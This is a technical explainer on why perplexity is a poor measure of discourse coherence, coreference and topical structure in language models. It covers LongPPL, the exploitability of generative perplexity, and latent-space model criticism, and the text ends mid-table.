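# Evaluating language models for discourse coherence and coreference beyond perplexity

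## Perplexity, coherence, coreference and topical structure

A language model assigns probabilities to text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. It can write by repeatedly choosing one of those words and adding it to the text. Researchers usually grade language models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote; lower is better. Perplexity is an average over single words and pieces of words, but much of what makes a document readable depends on longer stretches of text. A story can change its heroine's name halfway through, or an encyclopedia article can report the same death twice, while every sentence still reads smoothly. Linguists call a connected group of sentences a *discourse*, and a body of research now tests whether language models can keep a discourse coherent. The methods range from computing statistics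 on whole documents to inspecting the models' internal workings.

### From one prediction to a score

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The chapter *Large Language Models* in Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* explains that, at each position during training, the model receives the correct text so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

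Psycholinguists call this negative logarithm *surprisal*. It is zero for a token the model gave probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero. *Surprisal theory*, which *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) traces to papers by Hale (2001) and Levy (2008), holds that the less expected a word is in its context, the more effort it takes to read. Researchers test the theory against reading times. Surprisals add up, so *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), which compares models with people reading Chinese, computes a word's surprisal by summing over its tokens. Summing over a whole document gives the negative logarithm of the document's probability.

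That total grows with length. To compare a short text with a long one, researchers divide by the number of tokens, and then take the exponential to undo the logarithm. The result is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token *i* given all the tokens before it. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) credits the measure to Jelinek and colleagues in 1977.

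Take a text of four tokens, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| oven | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| failed | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| again | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The surprisals sum to 4.16 and average 1.04, and the exponential of 1.04 is about 2.83. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result, since the product is 1/64 and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.83. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses the perplexity of single tokens, which is one divided by the probability, or 2, 4, 2 and 4 here. These average 3 rather than 2.83, because the perplexity of a text is calculated by averaging the surprisals before taking the exponential.

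A perplexity of 2.83 means the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it had faced an even choice among 2.83 tokens at each step. *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, illustrates this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue".

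The same chapter reports the perplexity of three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the preceding word 170, and the one that used the preceding two words 109. Using two words of context lowered perplexity by almost nine tenths, even though two words carry almost no information about how an article is organized.

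Perplexity became the standard score for practical reasons. A surer test is to build the language model into a translator or speech recogniser and measure whether the system improves, but that is expensive. Perplexity takes one run of the model over a text and needs no human labels, because the correct next words are already in the text. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) add in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* that researchers can compute it on a text of any length. Perplexity is also the exponential of the average training loss, so every training run produces it. The test text must not appear in the training data, and two models must share a vocabulary for their scores to be comparable. Better perplexity usually goes with better performance on real tasks, but does not guarantee it.

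### Human text, generated text and the model that scores it

People put these probabilities to three different uses, and a claim about one of them often passes for a claim about another.

*Held-out perplexity*, the use of perplexity described so far, scores a model on human-written text it has not trained on. At every position, the model receives the correct preceding words, whatever it predicted earlier. The score therefore measures how well the model predicts the next word from human-written context.

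*Generative perplexity* is the perplexity that a second, fixed model assigns to text written by the model under test. Researchers use it mostly for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Held-out perplexity is impractical for these models because nobody can efficiently compute the exact probability they give to a human document. The usual scorer is GPT-2 large, a model from 2019.

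The two scores look alike on paper. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, write them side by side. Let *P* be the distribution of human text, *G* the distribution of a generator's output, *R* the model that computes the probabilities, and *L* the length of a text in tokens. Then

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{held-out}} = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R)\right]$$

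$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{gen}} = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)\right]$$

*H* is entropy, which measures how varied a source of text is, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. In the held-out formula, *R* is the model under test and *H(P)* is the entropy of the human text, which is the same for every model, so any difference in score comes from the divergence. In the generative formula, *R* is the fixed scorer and *H(G)* is the entropy of the generator under test. A generator can lower its score by matching the scorer more closely or by producing less varied text. A generator that always produces the scorer's single most probable text gets the best possible score, better than that of a perfect copy of the scorer.

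Franca and Tong then showed how easy this is to exploit with generators that involve no training. One of them lists the 400 most common tokens of a web-text corpus in order of frequency and repeats the list when it reaches the end, so its output opens with tokens such as the comma, "the", "of" and "and". It got a generative perplexity of 19.6, compared with 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 17.1 for real text from the corpus. On a second corpus, LM1B, a similar list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, far better than the 56.9 for real text.

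Researchers commonly guard against such tricks by also reporting the variety of tokens within each sample. The 400-token list passes that check too, scoring higher than real text, because it is a list of different words. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) found a subtler problem with using the two measures together. A small change in how a model samples its words can reverse the ranking of the models while hardly changing the variety figure.

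Neither perplexity directly measures the *quality of the text* a model writes from its own output, which is what readers ultimately care about. That quality also depends on how a token is chosen from the model's probabilities at each step. *Large Language Models* describes the usual options. Always taking the most likely token gives generic and often repetitive prose. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities gives mostly sensible text, but there are so many rare, odd tokens that some get chosen even though each is unlikely. A setting called *temperature* allows a compromise between the two. In the textbook's toy example, the most likely of four words has a probability of 0.44, which rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at a temperature of 0.1. These choices don't change the model or its held-out perplexity, but they can greatly change the documents it writes.

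When a language model generates text, it continues from its own earlier words, including its mistakes. If it gives a character the wrong name in the second paragraph, that name becomes part of the context for the third. In training and held-out testing, the model instead predicts each word from the correct preceding text, even after a wrong guess. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that it can cause a whole chain of reasoning to collapse. How often errors compound in long documents is an empirical question that held-out scores can't answer.

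### One passage, three properties

Three properties of documents matter most in what follows: discourse coherence, coreference and topical structure. Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022), in *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, tested language models on each of them separately. A short invented passage has all three:

> Ida Brandt opened a bakery in Aarhus in 1998. Her brother Niels kept the accounts. The oven failed in the first winter. She borrowed money from him and bought a new one. The shop's rye bread won a national prize. In 2011 Ida retired and the bakery closed.

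*Discourse coherence* is the property that the sentences and sections of a text connect and follow in a sensible order. If the oven fails and Ida borrows money, for example, the second event is a response to the first. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Discourse Coherence*, illustrate a failure with an example from a 1979 paper by Hobbs, in which a sentence about John taking a train from Paris to Istanbul is followed by one about his liking spinach. Readers look for a link, such as a spinach shortage in France, and that search is evidence that they expect one. *Local* coherence consists of links between neighbouring sentences. *Global* coherence concerns the plan of the whole document, such as a scientific article with its methods before its results, or a life told from founding to retirement.

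*Coreference* is the relation between expressions that refer to the same entity. In *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin call each such expression a *mention*, the earlier mention that a pronoun refers back to its *antecedent*, and the full set of mentions of one entity a *coreference chain*. In the passage, Ida's chain is "Ida Brandt", "Her", "She", "Ida". Niels's chain is "Her brother Niels", "him", and the chain for the business is "a bakery", "The shop", "the bakery". "A new one" is not in the same chain as "The oven" because, although "one" stands for the noun "oven", the phrase refers to a second oven.

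*Topical structure* refers to which topics occur in a document and which tend to occur together. Baking, for instance, tends to occur with shops, accounts and loans. Deng and colleagues give the example of a document about poets, which is more likely to discuss publishers than football.

Here is the passage again, with one error of each kind:

> Ida Brandt opened a bakery in Aarhus in 1998. In 2011 Ida retired and the bakery closed. Her brother Niels kept the accounts. The oven failed in the first winter. She borrowed money from her and bought a new one. A young goalkeeper won a national prize.

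Each sentence is good English by itself. The bakery's closing now comes before the oven trouble, and nothing signals a flashback, so coherence suffers even though the wording of the moved sentence is unchanged. "Her" in the fifth sentence has no antecedent, because it cannot grammatically refer to Ida, the subject of the same clause, and the passage has no other woman. This error replaces one word out of 48, which is roughly why an average over tokens can miss it. The goalkeeper comes from a topic unrelated to the rest of the passage.

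The three properties overlap. The sentence about the goalkeeper, for example, also breaks local coherence, because nothing connects it to the oven or the loan, and Jurafsky and Martin treat staying on topic as one kind of local coherence. Shuffling the original passage separates topical structure from coherence, because it preserves the topics but destroys the coherence. The topic model that Deng and colleagues used also ignores word order, so a language model could do well on their topic test while putting everything in the wrong order.

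### Explicit markers and implicit relations

The oven's failure led to the loan, but the passage leaves the reader to infer this. Such an unstated link is an *implicit relation*. A writer could make it explicit with a *connective*, such as "so", "because", "although" or "as a result": "The oven failed in the first winter, so she borrowed money from him and bought a new one." A writer can also choose the wrong connective. "The oven failed in the first winter. Nevertheless, she borrowed money from him" is just as fluent but makes very little sense.

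The Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of texts with hand-labelled discourse relations, has roughly 18,000 explicit relations and 16,000 implicit ones. For each implicit relation, annotators chose a connective that could have stood there and then labelled its sense, because connectives can be ambiguous. "Since", for example, can mark a cause or a time. Jurafsky and Martin put the share of relations with an explicit connective at 47 per cent in English and 22 per cent in Chinese.

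Deng and colleagues use "explicit markers" to mean section titles, not connectives. In a longer article on Ida Brandt, the first four sentences of the original passage might stand under the title "Founding" and the last two under "Later years". They trained models on articles with and without their titles, and looked at whether the sections of the generated articles came in a plausible order. Other studies keep or delete connectives and test whether a model gets the relation between two neighbouring sentences right. A title labels a whole stretch of text, while a connective joins two clauses or sentences and has no bearing on where the next section should go. A model that needs titles to order its sections may therefore handle a missing "because" well, and a model that needs connectives may order its sections well without titles.

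## Why a low perplexity can hide discourse failures

In principle, perplexity reflects the whole structure of a document. By the *chain rule* of probability, the surprisals of a document's tokens add up exactly to the negative logarithm of the document's probability. If the sections of a biography come in a sensible order, or a pronoun on page five refers to a name from page two, that regularity raises the probability of some token. The Kullback–Leibler term in the formula for held-out perplexity is zero only for a model whose probabilities match those of human text, so a model that reproduced human writing perfectly, including its organization and use of pronouns, would have the lowest possible perplexity.

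Discourse order has a measurable effect on perplexity. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measured how much a passage's perplexity fell each time the preceding context was extended, then subtracted the drop produced by the same context in scrambled order. The remaining gain, which depends on order, was positive in all ten corpora out to about 1,000 tokens, the limit of the measurements. Sentence order contributed separately from word order within sentences. But the gain shrinks with distance, roughly as a power law with an exponent near 1, so text ten times further back has about a tenth of the influence.

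Perplexity is insensitive to discourse errors because it averages over all tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to 990 tokens of a 1,000-token text. At the other ten, the right token depends on earlier text, as with a pronoun that must be "him" and not "her", or the name of a brother last mentioned two pages back. Model A gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at each of these ten places, and model B gives it 0.1. Their surprisals differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, at each place, and by about 22 in total. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the difference is 0.022, so model B's perplexity is higher by a factor of e^0.022, or about 1.022. If model A has a perplexity of 12.0, model B has about 12.27.

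Before averaging over tokens, Model A gives the document a probability 9¹⁰ times as high, or about 3.5 billion times. Averaging reduces this gap to a 2 per cent difference in perplexity.

Model B can also make up the 2 per cent elsewhere. If it gives each of the other 990 tokens a probability about 2.2 per cent higher than model A does, say 0.511 instead of 0.500, the two models have the same perplexity. Slightly better guesses about commas and articles would offset losing track of the brother. Without that offset, in a text of 10,000 tokens with the same ten critical places, the perplexity is 12.0 for model A and 12.03 for model B.

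A severe enough failure does noticeably raise perplexity. If model B gave each of the ten tokens a probability of 0.0001, its perplexity over the 1,000 tokens would be 13.1. Perplexity is least useful for detecting a model that is moderately wrong in a few places.

### How few tokens depend on distant text

The figure of ten tokens in a thousand is hypothetical, but researchers have since measured something similar. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models on LongEval. The prompt has well over a thousand lines, each with its own label and number, and the model must report the number on one of them. Any model can predict most of the answer from the question, and only the number requires the long text. For Yi-6B-200K and CLEX-7B-64K, perplexity on the number tokens correlated closely with accuracy, while perplexity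 on the remaining tokens had almost no relation to it.

Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find the tokens that matter. They call the resulting score *LongPPL*, and it works like this:

1. A strong model, the *evaluator*, predicts every token of a document twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. The evaluator was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model.
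2. The *log-probability gain* of a token is the difference between the two predictions. If $l_i$ is the full preceding text and $s_i$ the short stretch, it is $\log p(x_i \mid l_i) - \log p(x_i \mid s_i)$.
3. The *log-probability value* is the first of those terms alone, $\log p(x_i \mid l_i)$.
4. A token is a *key token* if its gain is above 2 and its value is above −2. In plain probabilities, the distant text must make the token at least 7.4 times as likely, and the token must end up with a probability above 0.135.
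5. The model under test then predicts the same document, and its LongPPL is its perplexity over the key tokens $\mathcal{K}$ only:

$$\mathrm{LongPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Suppose the evaluator gives the name "Niels" a probability of 0.05 from the last 4,096 tokens and 0.6 from the whole document. The gain, or increase in log-probability, is 2.5, and the value, or log-probability given the whole document, is −0.5. Both are high enough to make "Niels" a key token. A "the" that goes from 0.50 to 0.52 is not a key token because its gain is too small. The condition on the value excludes tokens such as an odd word that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, which has a large gain but is still unlikely. On LongEval, the gain alone separated answer tokens from the others with 85.6 per cent accuracy, and the gain and value together reached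 98.2 per cent.

On GovReport, a collection of long government reports, fewer than 10 per cent of tokens had a gain above 2. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure from a much larger count, which applied both conditions to 10,000 GovReport documents with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B as evaluator. Key tokens made up 1.42 per cent of the 327 million tokens evaluated, close to the 1 per cent of critical tokens assumed in the invented example. At that rate, a model that gives every key token half the probability another model does, and matches it everywhere else, has a perplexity only about 1 per cent higher.

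Fang and colleagues then correlated three scores on GovReport with results on three long-context benchmarks, across a range of models. LongBench mostly contains realistic tasks, such as summarisation and answering questions over several documents, while LongEval and RULER are synthetic and mostly contain retrieval tasks. A good score should have a strong negative correlation with benchmark results, since lower perplexity ought to go with better performance.

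| Score | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL with graded weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL with key tokens only | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

(The abstract gives −0.96 for LongBench.) Ordinary perplexity correlated only weakly with benchmark scores, and on two benchmarks higher perplexity went with higher scores. The middle row is for a variant that keeps every token but gives more weight to those that distant text makes easier to predict. Its correlation with the benchmarks was much weaker than that of the strict cut-off.

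Training has the same problem because the usual loss is also a plain average. One remedy is *token weighting*, which multiplies each token's loss by a weight before summing. Fang and colleagues set the weight to the ratio of the token's probability under the long context to its probability under the short one, capped at 5. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on books. After 200 steps, its accuracy on LongEval was 46 per cent, compared with 24 per cent after ordinary training. On LongBench, the score rose from 26.9 to 28.2. Weighting helped most on tasks that involved looking something up.

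*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) treats token weights as a form of data curation and cites a 2024 study by Levy and colleagues in which perplexity correlated negatively with long-range reasoning. It also cites a rival explanation, that the test text has too few long-range dependencies for any score to reflect them.

### Low perplexity from nearby words

If so few tokens depend on distant text, a model should still reach a low perplexity without it. Several studies have found this. The older ones used models that are now outdated, but they established the pattern.

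*Giraffe* (2023) compared perplexity with two tasks that require a model to pull answers from anywhere in a long input. As inputs grew, some models' task scores dropped steeply while their perplexity hardly changed. Perplexity also ranked the models differently than the tasks did. It did rise sharply once the input was too long for a model to handle at all, so it could be used to detect complete failure.

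Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, ran a cleaner test on 50 books. Three models built for long inputs processed 76,000 tokens at a time. LLaMA2-7B, which can handle only 4,096 tokens, predicted each token from the 4,000 before it. The figures below are average surprisals, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is still better.

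| Model | Text available | Average surprisal | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 76,000 tokens | 1.878 | 6.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 4,000 tokens | 1.935 | not tested |
| LongLoRA | 76,000 tokens | 2.002 | 48.5% |
| Yi | 76,000 tokens | 2.069 | 38% |

LLaMA2, which could use only a few pages of context at a time, had lower perplexity than two of the three long-context models. YaRN had the lowest perplexity but found the requested line in a long list only 6.5 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because LLaMA2's sliding window gives nearly every token a full 4,000 tokens of context, while the other models start each 76,000-token chunk with no earlier context, and Yi uses a different vocabulary. But LongLoRA and YaRN both extend LLaMA2, and the contrast between them is the strongest evidence in the table against relying on perplexity.

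In their other 2024 paper, on the tokens that benefit from distant text, Hu and colleagues doubled the context step by step from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. Perplexity fell slightly at each doubling, the net result of 40 to 55 per cent of tokens becoming easier to predict and 35 to 45 per cent becoming harder. Nouns and adjectives gained most, especially the first token of a word. Tokens also gained more when the added text repeated the five-token phrase they belonged to, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. Such a phrase could be a character's full name, so some of this gain may reflect a model keeping track of its characters. But copying a frequent string would also produce this gain, and perplexity cannot distinguish the two.

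The models became more confident as the text got longer, whether or not their top guess was right. Hu and colleagues suspect that this added confidence alone accounts for part of the fall in perplexity.

*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which examines how minor architectural choices affect a model's ability to work with longer inputs, also found that neither pretraining loss nor long-context training loss correlated well with long-context ability. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) tested a common method of extending a trained model to longer inputs by rescaling how it encodes word positions. On an arithmetic task with 8,192 tokens, the method cut perplexity from over 100 to 4.39, but the share of exactly correct answers stayed low.

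In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of small model, six of which combine full attention, where every token can draw on all earlier ones, with a cheaper mechanism. The models' validation losses were almost identical throughout training, but their LongPPL differed widely early on and converged later. The validation texts averaged only 498 tokens, so the loss could not measure the use of distant text. The researchers also explain why one model's LongPPL was the slowest to improve. Its cheaper mechanism covered the last 2,048 tokens, which was enough to predict most next words, so the full-attention layers had little pressure to look further back and learned to do so late. Averaging the loss over all tokens therefore delayed the learning of this skill as well as hiding it in evaluation.

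None of these tasks tests discourse directly. ChapterBreak comes closer, since a model must identify the actual beginning of a book's next chapter, but there too lower perplexity does not reliably mean better performance.

### Confidence without accuracy

Averaging is one weakness of perplexity. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) set out to prove how severe this weakness can be. They chose a task with clear right and wrong answers, in which the model receives a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and must reproduce the string.

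The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the model is a transformer that generates from left to right and whose position encoding is *compact* in the proof's sense, as most current methods are. Second, the model always outputs its most probable symbol. Third, there is an infinite string whose every prefix the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, for some fixed $\gamma$ below one half.

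The proof then uses an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues (2025). If two inputs of the same length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model's output probabilities for them are almost equal. Now take a long string that the model copies well and flip one bit. The flipped bit is such a small share of the string that the model still writes out the original, so its copy is wrong. But only one term in the average is bad, and numerical safeguards keep that term finite, so its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the string grows. The failed copy's perplexity therefore approaches that of the successful one, and it tends to 1, the best possible value, if the model is completely certain about the original.

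Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives every correct bit of a 1,000-bit string a probability of 0.99, but after one bit is flipped, it gives the changed bit a probability of 0.01. Perplexity rises only from 1.010 to 1.015. For a 10,000-bit string, it rises only to 1.011. Under the theorem's conditions, the gradient, which training uses to adjust the model, also vanishes on the failed string, so training can't easily correct the error.

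Veličković and colleagues checked this on a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, a small general-purpose model from 2025. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew, the model's predictions and perplexities for the two became more alike. The probability of copying the final one fell sharply, while the all-zeros string stayed easy to copy. The curves for Gemma were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to the line or its turn.

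Copying bits resembles discourse in that both can involve a long, mostly predictable text in which one small difference decides whether the output is right. A report that states a date once and must restate it correctly 40 pages later has roughly this form. Beyond that, the analogy is loose. The theorem guarantees that a bad string exists but doesn't establish how often a reader would meet one. It also assumes near-certain prediction, whereas even a good model is unsure of most words in ordinary prose. The theorem is best read as showing that length alone cannot make perplexity reliable. The claim that models lose track of characters needs evidence from actual stories.

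The second half of the paper concerns a weakness that would remain without any averaging. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right in a share $a$ of cases, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability $1-\gamma$. The logarithm of its perplexity is

$$-a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

Many combinations of accuracy and confidence give the same value, and Veličković and colleagues plot these as *iso-perplexity curves*. A few invented models put through the formula show the consequences:

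| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.96 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 2.15 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.81 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The second model is ten points more accurate than the first but has worse perplexity. At a confidence of 0.90, a model would have to be right 74 per cent of the time to match the first model's perplexity. The last model is five points less accurate than the third but has better perplexity, because the third model's confidence was far too low for its 80 per cent accuracy.

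Perplexity fairly penalizes a model that is 90 per cent sure of its predictions but right only 70 per cent of the time, because its probabilities are inaccurate. This matters when a system samples words from those probabilities. But when a system always picks the most probable word, only the ranking of the candidates counts, and the less accurate model will write more wrong words even if its perplexity is better.

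To see how often this happens in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, saving it every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training. On strings as short as those in training, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. Perplexity can therefore mislead in either direction, since it hid a failure in the copy task and ranked the most accurate model near the bottom here. Long documents are likely to cause similar problems, because a model may have trained on few texts of that length.

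### Scoring against the correct text

All the held-out figures above come from *teacher forcing*, in which the model reads the correct preceding text at every position. A wrong guess adds only that token's surprisal to the total, and the model then continues from the correct word, so the figures leave out any later errors the wrong word would have caused.

The two models that differ at ten tokens in a thousand have similar held-out perplexities, 12.0 for model A and 12.27 for model B, but they perform very differently when each writes such a text by sampling from its own probabilities. If the ten choices are independent, model A gets all ten right in 35 per cent of its attempts, while model B has a one in ten billion chance of doing so.

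Held-out perplexity also doesn't measure what a model does after it makes a mistake. Suppose two models each name Ida Brandt's brother Niels, then call him Lars a page later. One might use Lars consistently from then on, while the other alternates between the two names for the rest of the story. Held-out perplexity doesn't help distinguish these models, because the human text never calls him Lars. It also doesn't measure how well a model recovers after repeating itself or putting a section in the wrong place.

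As Veličković and colleagues recount, Theis and colleagues showed in 2015 that a generative model can have an excellent likelihood and produce poor samples, or have a poor likelihood and produce excellent samples. An example of the first case is a mixture that writes a document from a good model 1 per cent of the time and produces random tokens the other 99 per cent. The mixture gives any human document at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model does, so the natural log of the probability drops by at most about 4.6. Over 1,000 tokens, this raises perplexity from 12.0 to no more than 12.06, an increase of about half a per cent, even though 99 per cent of the documents the mixture writes are gibberish.

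Perplexity is computed with teacher forcing, so the mixture predicts each word from the human text before it. After a few sensible words, it can give its useless component almost no weight and predict as well as the good model. When it generates text from scratch, it usually stays with the useless component. Conversely, a program that reprints novels from a library produces coherent pages but has infinite perplexity on a new novel.

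The same separation appears in real language models, although they are not mixtures of this kind. Holtzman and colleagues (2019) compared ways of choosing words from the same model. *Beam search*, which looks for a continuation with a high total probability, produced text with a higher likelihood but worse quality than *nucleus sampling*, which draws at random from the most likely words and discards the rest. Deng and colleagues used a synthetic language, whose hidden structure they knew exactly, to show that good perplexity does not guarantee sound structure.

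### Does reweighting rescue perplexity?

The case for perplexity is stronger than studies from 2023 and 2024 suggested. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that ordinary perplexity correlates significantly with long-context results when all the models descend from one base. Researchers extended LLaMA2-7B with several methods, including YaRN and LongLoRA, and perplexity on GovReport tracked scores on LongBench, RULER and a test of finding a single planted sentence. This makes sense because models with a common base and vocabulary differ mainly in how they use long inputs. Across unrelated models, differences in how well they predict everyday words can hide differences in how they use long inputs.

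LongPPL goes further and works across unrelated models. In the October 2026 study that counted key tokens, Qiao and colleagues also found LongPPL smooth enough to forecast. They fitted a formula to it in models of up to 245 million parameters (not counting the table of word representations) and predicted its values for a model more than three times as large. As that model's LongPPL fell during long-context training, its RULER score rose.

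Token probabilities contain usable information about long-range skill, but averaging over all tokens equally hides it. The claim that "perplexity fails on long text" is therefore wrong if it means that this information is missing. However, there are several reasons to doubt that LongPPL measures anything about discourse.

LongPPL depends on a second model, the evaluator, to choose the tokens it scores. Fang and colleagues got similar correlations with Mistral Large 2 and Llama-3.1-8B as evaluators, so the exact choice may matter little for retrieval. But a token counts as a key token only if the evaluator predicts it reasonably well from the full text. If the evaluator misses a link, such as the one that settles which of two sisters "she" refers to, that link never enters the score. LongPPL can therefore show that a model is worse than its evaluator at something the evaluator can do, but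 it can't detect failures that both share.

The window length is a bigger problem for discourse. A token counts as key only if text more than 4,096 tokens back (roughly 3,000 English words) makes it easier to predict. The wrong "her" in the story of Ida Brandt can be traced to the sentence before it, as can most pronoun and connective errors. An article of ordinary length may have no key tokens. A shorter window is possible (Fang and colleagues mention 64 tokens when they introduce the idea), but the published correlations come from the 4,096-token window.

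Estimates can also be unstable. When Qiao and colleagues computed LongPPL for their hybrid models, texts with fewer than ten key tokens sometimes produced enormous values, so they dropped those texts, leaving 8,898 of 10,000. In the October study, documents had between 6 and 7,127 key tokens, so the researchers pooled all the tokens instead of averaging over documents. Pooling gives a steadier number, but it lets a few documents with many key tokens count for far more than the rest, and a score for any single document would still be unreliable.

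LongPPL, the reweighted score, has done worse than ordinary perplexity on short texts. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on school mathematics problems with 14 styles of worked solution. They then compared measurements that might predict the accuracy each style produced without running the final test. Ordinary perplexity of the solutions under the original model had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, while two LongPPL calculations gave 0.60 and 0.62. This task is far from judging prose, and LongPPL wasn't built for it, but the result shows that discarding most of the tokens can lose useful information.

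LongPPL's −0.96 correlation is with scores on LongBench, LongEval and RULER, which test whether a model can find, combine or condense information in a text it receives. A model could excel at all three and still write a novel whose chapters contradict each other. Like ordinary perplexity, LongPPL also has the model read the correct human text up to every key token. This matters most here, because it means LongPPL does not test whether the model would rename a heroine halfway through a story of its own.

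## Comparing hidden structure in generated and real text

To learn whether a model organizes its documents coherently, researchers have to compare its writing with human writing. A word-by-word comparison is little use because two good articles on the same subject may not share a sentence. Outlines are easier to compare, and Deng and colleagues compared them using *model criticism in latent space*, a statistical technique that labels each part of a document and then computes the probability of the label sequence.

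### Criticising a model through its hidden variables

In statistics, *model criticism* means looking for ways a model fails to fit its data. Seth, Murray and Williams (2017), in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, prefer the term to "model validation" because all models are strictly wrong and so cannot be validated. The usual method is to generate data from the model and check whether it resembles the real data. This requires choosing a statistic to compute on both, and the possible choices are unlimited.

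Many models can also be evaluated through their *latent variables*, unobserved quantities that the model uses to explain the data. In a model of articles, the words are observed and the type of each section could be latent. Such a model has a *prior*, the probability of each combination of section types before the words are observed, and a *likelihood*, the probability of the words given the types. Bayes' rule combines them into a *posterior*, the probability of each combination of types given the words.

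Seth and colleagues start from the fact that there are two equivalent ways to draw latent variables and data together from a model: draw the latent variables from the prior and then the data, or draw the data and then the latent variables from the posterior. So if the real data came from the model, latent variables drawn from the posterior given that data should look like draws from the prior. One draw is too little to test a distribution, so they pool many variables that share the same prior and test them together.

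A transformer has no latent variables of this kind. Deng and colleagues therefore bring in a second model that does, the *critic*, a simple probabilistic model of one aspect of text. The procedure is:

1. Choose a critic. For section order, its latent variables $z$ are section types. Its prior $P_c(z)$ gives the probability of a sequence of types, and $P_c(x \mid z)$ gives the probability of the words $x$ in those sections.
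2. Sample documents from the language model. Deng and colleagues draw each token from the model's full probabilities, with no temperature adjustment, because they want to examine the distribution the model has learned.
3. Infer the labels of each document with the critic's posterior, $P_c(z \mid x)$.
4. Compute how probable those labels are under the critic's prior.
5. Do the same for real documents and compare the two scores.

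For a single document, the score in step 4 is

$$T_c(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_c(z\mid x)}\log P_c(z)$$

This is the surprisal of the labels, averaged over the labels the critic considers possible for that text. Averaging again over a whole collection of documents, with distribution $P_x$, gives the *latent negative log-likelihood*:

$$T_c(P_x) = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_x}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_c(z\mid x)}\log P_c(z)$$

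If each document has a sequence of $M$ labels, dividing by $M$ and taking the exponential gives the *latent perplexity*:

$$\text{Latent PPL}(P_x) = \exp\left(\frac{T_c(P_x)}{M}\right)$$

The words affect this score only through the labels they lead to.

Take a critic for articles about small shops, with three section types and invented probabilities. Articles open with a section on the shop's founding half the time. After a founding section, the next is about products with probability 0.4, about the shop's closure with probability 0.4, and a second founding section with probability 0.02. After products comes closure with probability 0.5. Two generated articles then score as follows:

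| Article | Section types | Probabilities | Average surprisal | Latent perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
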